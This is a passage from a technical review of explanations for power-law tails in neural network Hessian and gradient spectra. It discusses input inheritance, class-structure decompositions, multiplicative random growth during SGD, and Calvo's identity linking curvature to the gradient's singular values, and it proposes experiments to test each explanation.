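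A parallel result comes from the visual cortex of mice, where the eigenvalues of the covariance of neural responses decay roughly as 1/k. They still follow a power law when experimenters whiten the images to remove their spatial correlations. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* concludes that direct inheritance from the input cannot fully explain the power law. It also cites a reanalysis in which a broken power law, with different exponents in different ranges, fits the mouse data better than a single one.

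The same experiment would work for networks. One would whiten the training inputs so that every direction has equal variance, retrain, and fit G again. If β does not change, the tail does not come from the covariance of the raw inputs. A stricter test would use synthetic inputs with several chosen exponents and check whether β follows them.

### Groups of classes

The labels also impose structure. Papyan refined the grouping of gradients by class described earlier into an exact decomposition:

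G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_(c=c′)

The first three terms are the levels described earlier, for classes, pairs of classes and individual images. The last term covers the pairs where the true class c equals the possible class c′. It is close to zero once training has converged, because the average gradients for the correct labels nearly vanish.

Papyan subtracts one term from G and estimates the spectrum again, which he calls a knockout. In the earlier VGG11 experiment, the small group of eigenvalues that disappeared when G_cross was subtracted lay below the main bulk. In his general scheme, this group lies between the outliers and the bulk, so its position varies between networks.

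A mixture of such groups can look like a power law. Suppose that a network with ten classes has 10 eigenvalues near 100, 90 near 10 and 900 near 1. Each tenfold increase in rank lowers λ about tenfold, so the steps follow a line with s = 1 and β = 2, and some spread within each group would smooth them. If each level has C times as many eigenvalues as the one above it, and they are r times smaller, the rank exponent is

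s = ln r / ln C

With 100 classes and the same r of 10, s would be 0.5. But LeNet's s was between 1.01 and 1.10 on all four datasets, including CIFAR-100. The groups could explain both cases only if r rose from about 10 to about 100 along with the number of classes, and the decomposition doesn't require that. With ten classes, the class and pair terms also supply only about 90 of the 1,000 fitted eigenvalues.

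Language models have far more groups, and their classes are very unequal. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs, so the eigenvalues ranked 10⁵ to 10⁷, where Meterez and colleagues fitted the tail, could all come from pairs. Word frequencies fall roughly as one over rank. If each pair contributes one eigenvalue proportional to the product of its two tokens' frequencies, the sorted eigenvalues have an average rank exponent of about 1.2 over those ranks, compared with the measured 0.96 for G. This is close enough to take seriously, but the calculation assumes that the pairs' average gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and that variation within the groups adds little. Both assumptions may be wrong.

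A knockout in a classifier with 100 classes would show whether the groups cause the tail. If G_within alone has the same exponent as G over the same ranks, they do not. Regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class, have no such groups, so a power-law tail in regression would show that classes are unnecessary. Papyan left regression for later work.

### Random growth during training

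Training itself can produce power laws. In 1973 Harry Kesten analysed quantities that a random process repeatedly multiplies and shifts:

x_(t+1) = a_t x_t + b_t

Stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic loss has this form. For one weight, a_t = 1 − ηh_t, where η is the step size and h_t is the curvature on the current batch. Suppose that after many steps the probability of |x| exceeding t is Ct^(−μ). For large t, the shift b_t hardly matters, and multiplying x by a random a changes the probability to Ct^(−μ) times the average of |a|^μ. The distribution can only stay the same if

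average of |a|^μ = 1

If x doubles with probability 0.2 and halves with probability 0.8, the average of a² is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, so μ = 2. Most steps shrink x, but rare runs of doublings create the tail. A weight matrix whose independent entries have this tail would have an eigenvalue density with exponent β = 1 + μ/2 = 2, which is close to many measured values.

The objection is that the mechanism acts on individual weights, which are not heavy-tailed in modern networks. Hodgkinson and colleagues add that the mechanism in its current form seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. They consider it an open question whether a similar process could act directly on the eigenvalues.

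*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) disputes the observation behind the objection. In its experiments, the connection weights gradually approached a power law late in training, but the Hessian and the covariance of the gradient noise had become heavy-tailed much earlier. The tail in the weights appeared too late to have caused the Hessian's, so this evidence still does not support Kesten's mechanism as an explanation for the Hessian.

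In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) apply the noise to the whole weight matrix. They show that the squared singular values follow Dyson Brownian motion, in which each value moves randomly and its neighbours repel it. This preserves the repulsion that Thamm and colleagues measured. They describe the resulting stationary densities as "gamma-type" with power-law tails, and their forecasts matched the evolution of spectra in transformers and fully connected networks. An ordinary gamma density, λ^(k−1)e^(−λ/θ) with k > 0, is a truncated power law with β = 1 − k, which is below 1. If theirs are ordinary gamma densities, they cannot produce the long tails with β between 2 and 4 reported for weight matrices.

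*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* also models training as random motion of a matrix, with a signal that can grow until isolated eigenvalues leave the bulk. The step size and the initial variance of the weights determine whether this happens. A smooth tail would require signals of many strengths, and the model would have to explain where that range comes from.

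If gradient noise causes the tail, β should rise with batch size, because larger batches reduce the fluctuations in a_t. Training on the full dataset at every step should then remove the tail. The weight spectra of Martin and Mahoney's miniature AlexNet fit this prediction, since they became heavy-tailed only as the batches shrank. In the Hessian of the language model, however, the tail exponent did not change with batch size, which is strong evidence against gradient noise as the cause of that tail.

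### Curvature and the gradient's singular values

Calvo approaches the exponent through the gradient of one layer, written as a matrix with singular values σ_k. Each singular value has a direction in the layer's parameters. He measured the curvature h_k along each direction with exact Hessian-vector products, then fitted three slopes on logarithmic axes, usually over the 20 largest singular values:

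- α, from h_k against σ_k
- γ, from σ_k against the rank k, with the sign reversed
- s, from h_k against the rank k, with the sign reversed

If h_k = cσ_k^α and σ_k = c′k^(−γ), then h_k ∝ k^(−αγ), so s = αγ. For the first layer of a ResNet18, α = 1.80 and γ = 1.73 give s = 3.12, while the fitted value was 3.17. The results cover 93 layers in five architectures and three datasets according to the abstract, but 89 layers according to the introduction. The median error was 1.9% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.6% on ImageNet.

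Calvo acknowledges that the identity is algebraic, but argues that the agreement has empirical content because α and γ come from different data. The data overlap, however. The singular values enter both α and γ, and the curvatures enter both α and s. For least-squares slopes,

αγ/s = r(σ,k) · r(h,σ) / r(h,k)

where each r is the size of the correlation between the logarithms of two quantities. If the σ_k follow an exact power law, the ratio is 1 whatever the curvatures are, even if they are random numbers. If all three correlations are 0.98, it is 0.98. An error of 1% to 2% therefore shows mainly that the three plots are nearly straight. (This assumes that the curvatures stay in the order of the singular values, and sorting them by size would change s slightly.)

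The plots also don't establish a power law. Calvo compared three models of the gradient's singular values, and a log-normal curve fitted best in 21 of 24 CIFAR layers. The log-normal also fitted best in 39 of 54 trained Tiny-ImageNet layers, and the power law fitted best in none of them. If h_k is a fixed power of σ_k, the curvatures bend in the same way as the singular values on logarithmic axes.

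The exponents also describe something different from the Hessian's tail, because they come from curvatures along at most a few dozen gradient directions per layer, and these directions need not be eigenvectors. The eight layers Calvo lists individually have s between 1.58 and 3.87, well above the 0.65 to 1.20 found for whole networks. Pooling the eigenvalues of many layers could give a smaller exponent, but only if the layers' overall curvatures differ widely, and the identity does not describe those differences.

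Given the identity, explaining why curvature decays means explaining why the gradient's singular values decay and what sets α. Calvo partly answers both questions. He finds α near 2 in convolutional layers and closer to 1 in many transformer layers, and attributes the lower values to layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's inputs) combined with a large number of outputs. In one group of GPT-2 layers, switching the task from predicting text to a two-way classification raised α from 0.73 to 1.59, so the task affects the exponent even when the architecture stays the same.

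He compared the singular values of the gradient in 15 layers of a ResNet50 with the covariances of each layer's inputs and δ vectors. The covariances matched the shape of the gradient's spectrum in 13 layers, and the input covariance was usually the main influence. This again raises the question of whether the tail is inherited, here from the layer's input activations instead of the raw data.

To test whether the identity predicts the Hessian's tail, one could fit α and γ on one half of the data, predict s, and compare it with the eigenvalues Lanczos finds for the same layer's Hessian on the other half. A mismatch well beyond the fitting error would show that curvature along gradient directions does not determine the layer's tail. Calvo also makes predictions that nobody has yet checked, including α near 1 in the attention layers of the large image model ViT-Large and below 1.2 in some layers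 of the language model LLaMA-7B.
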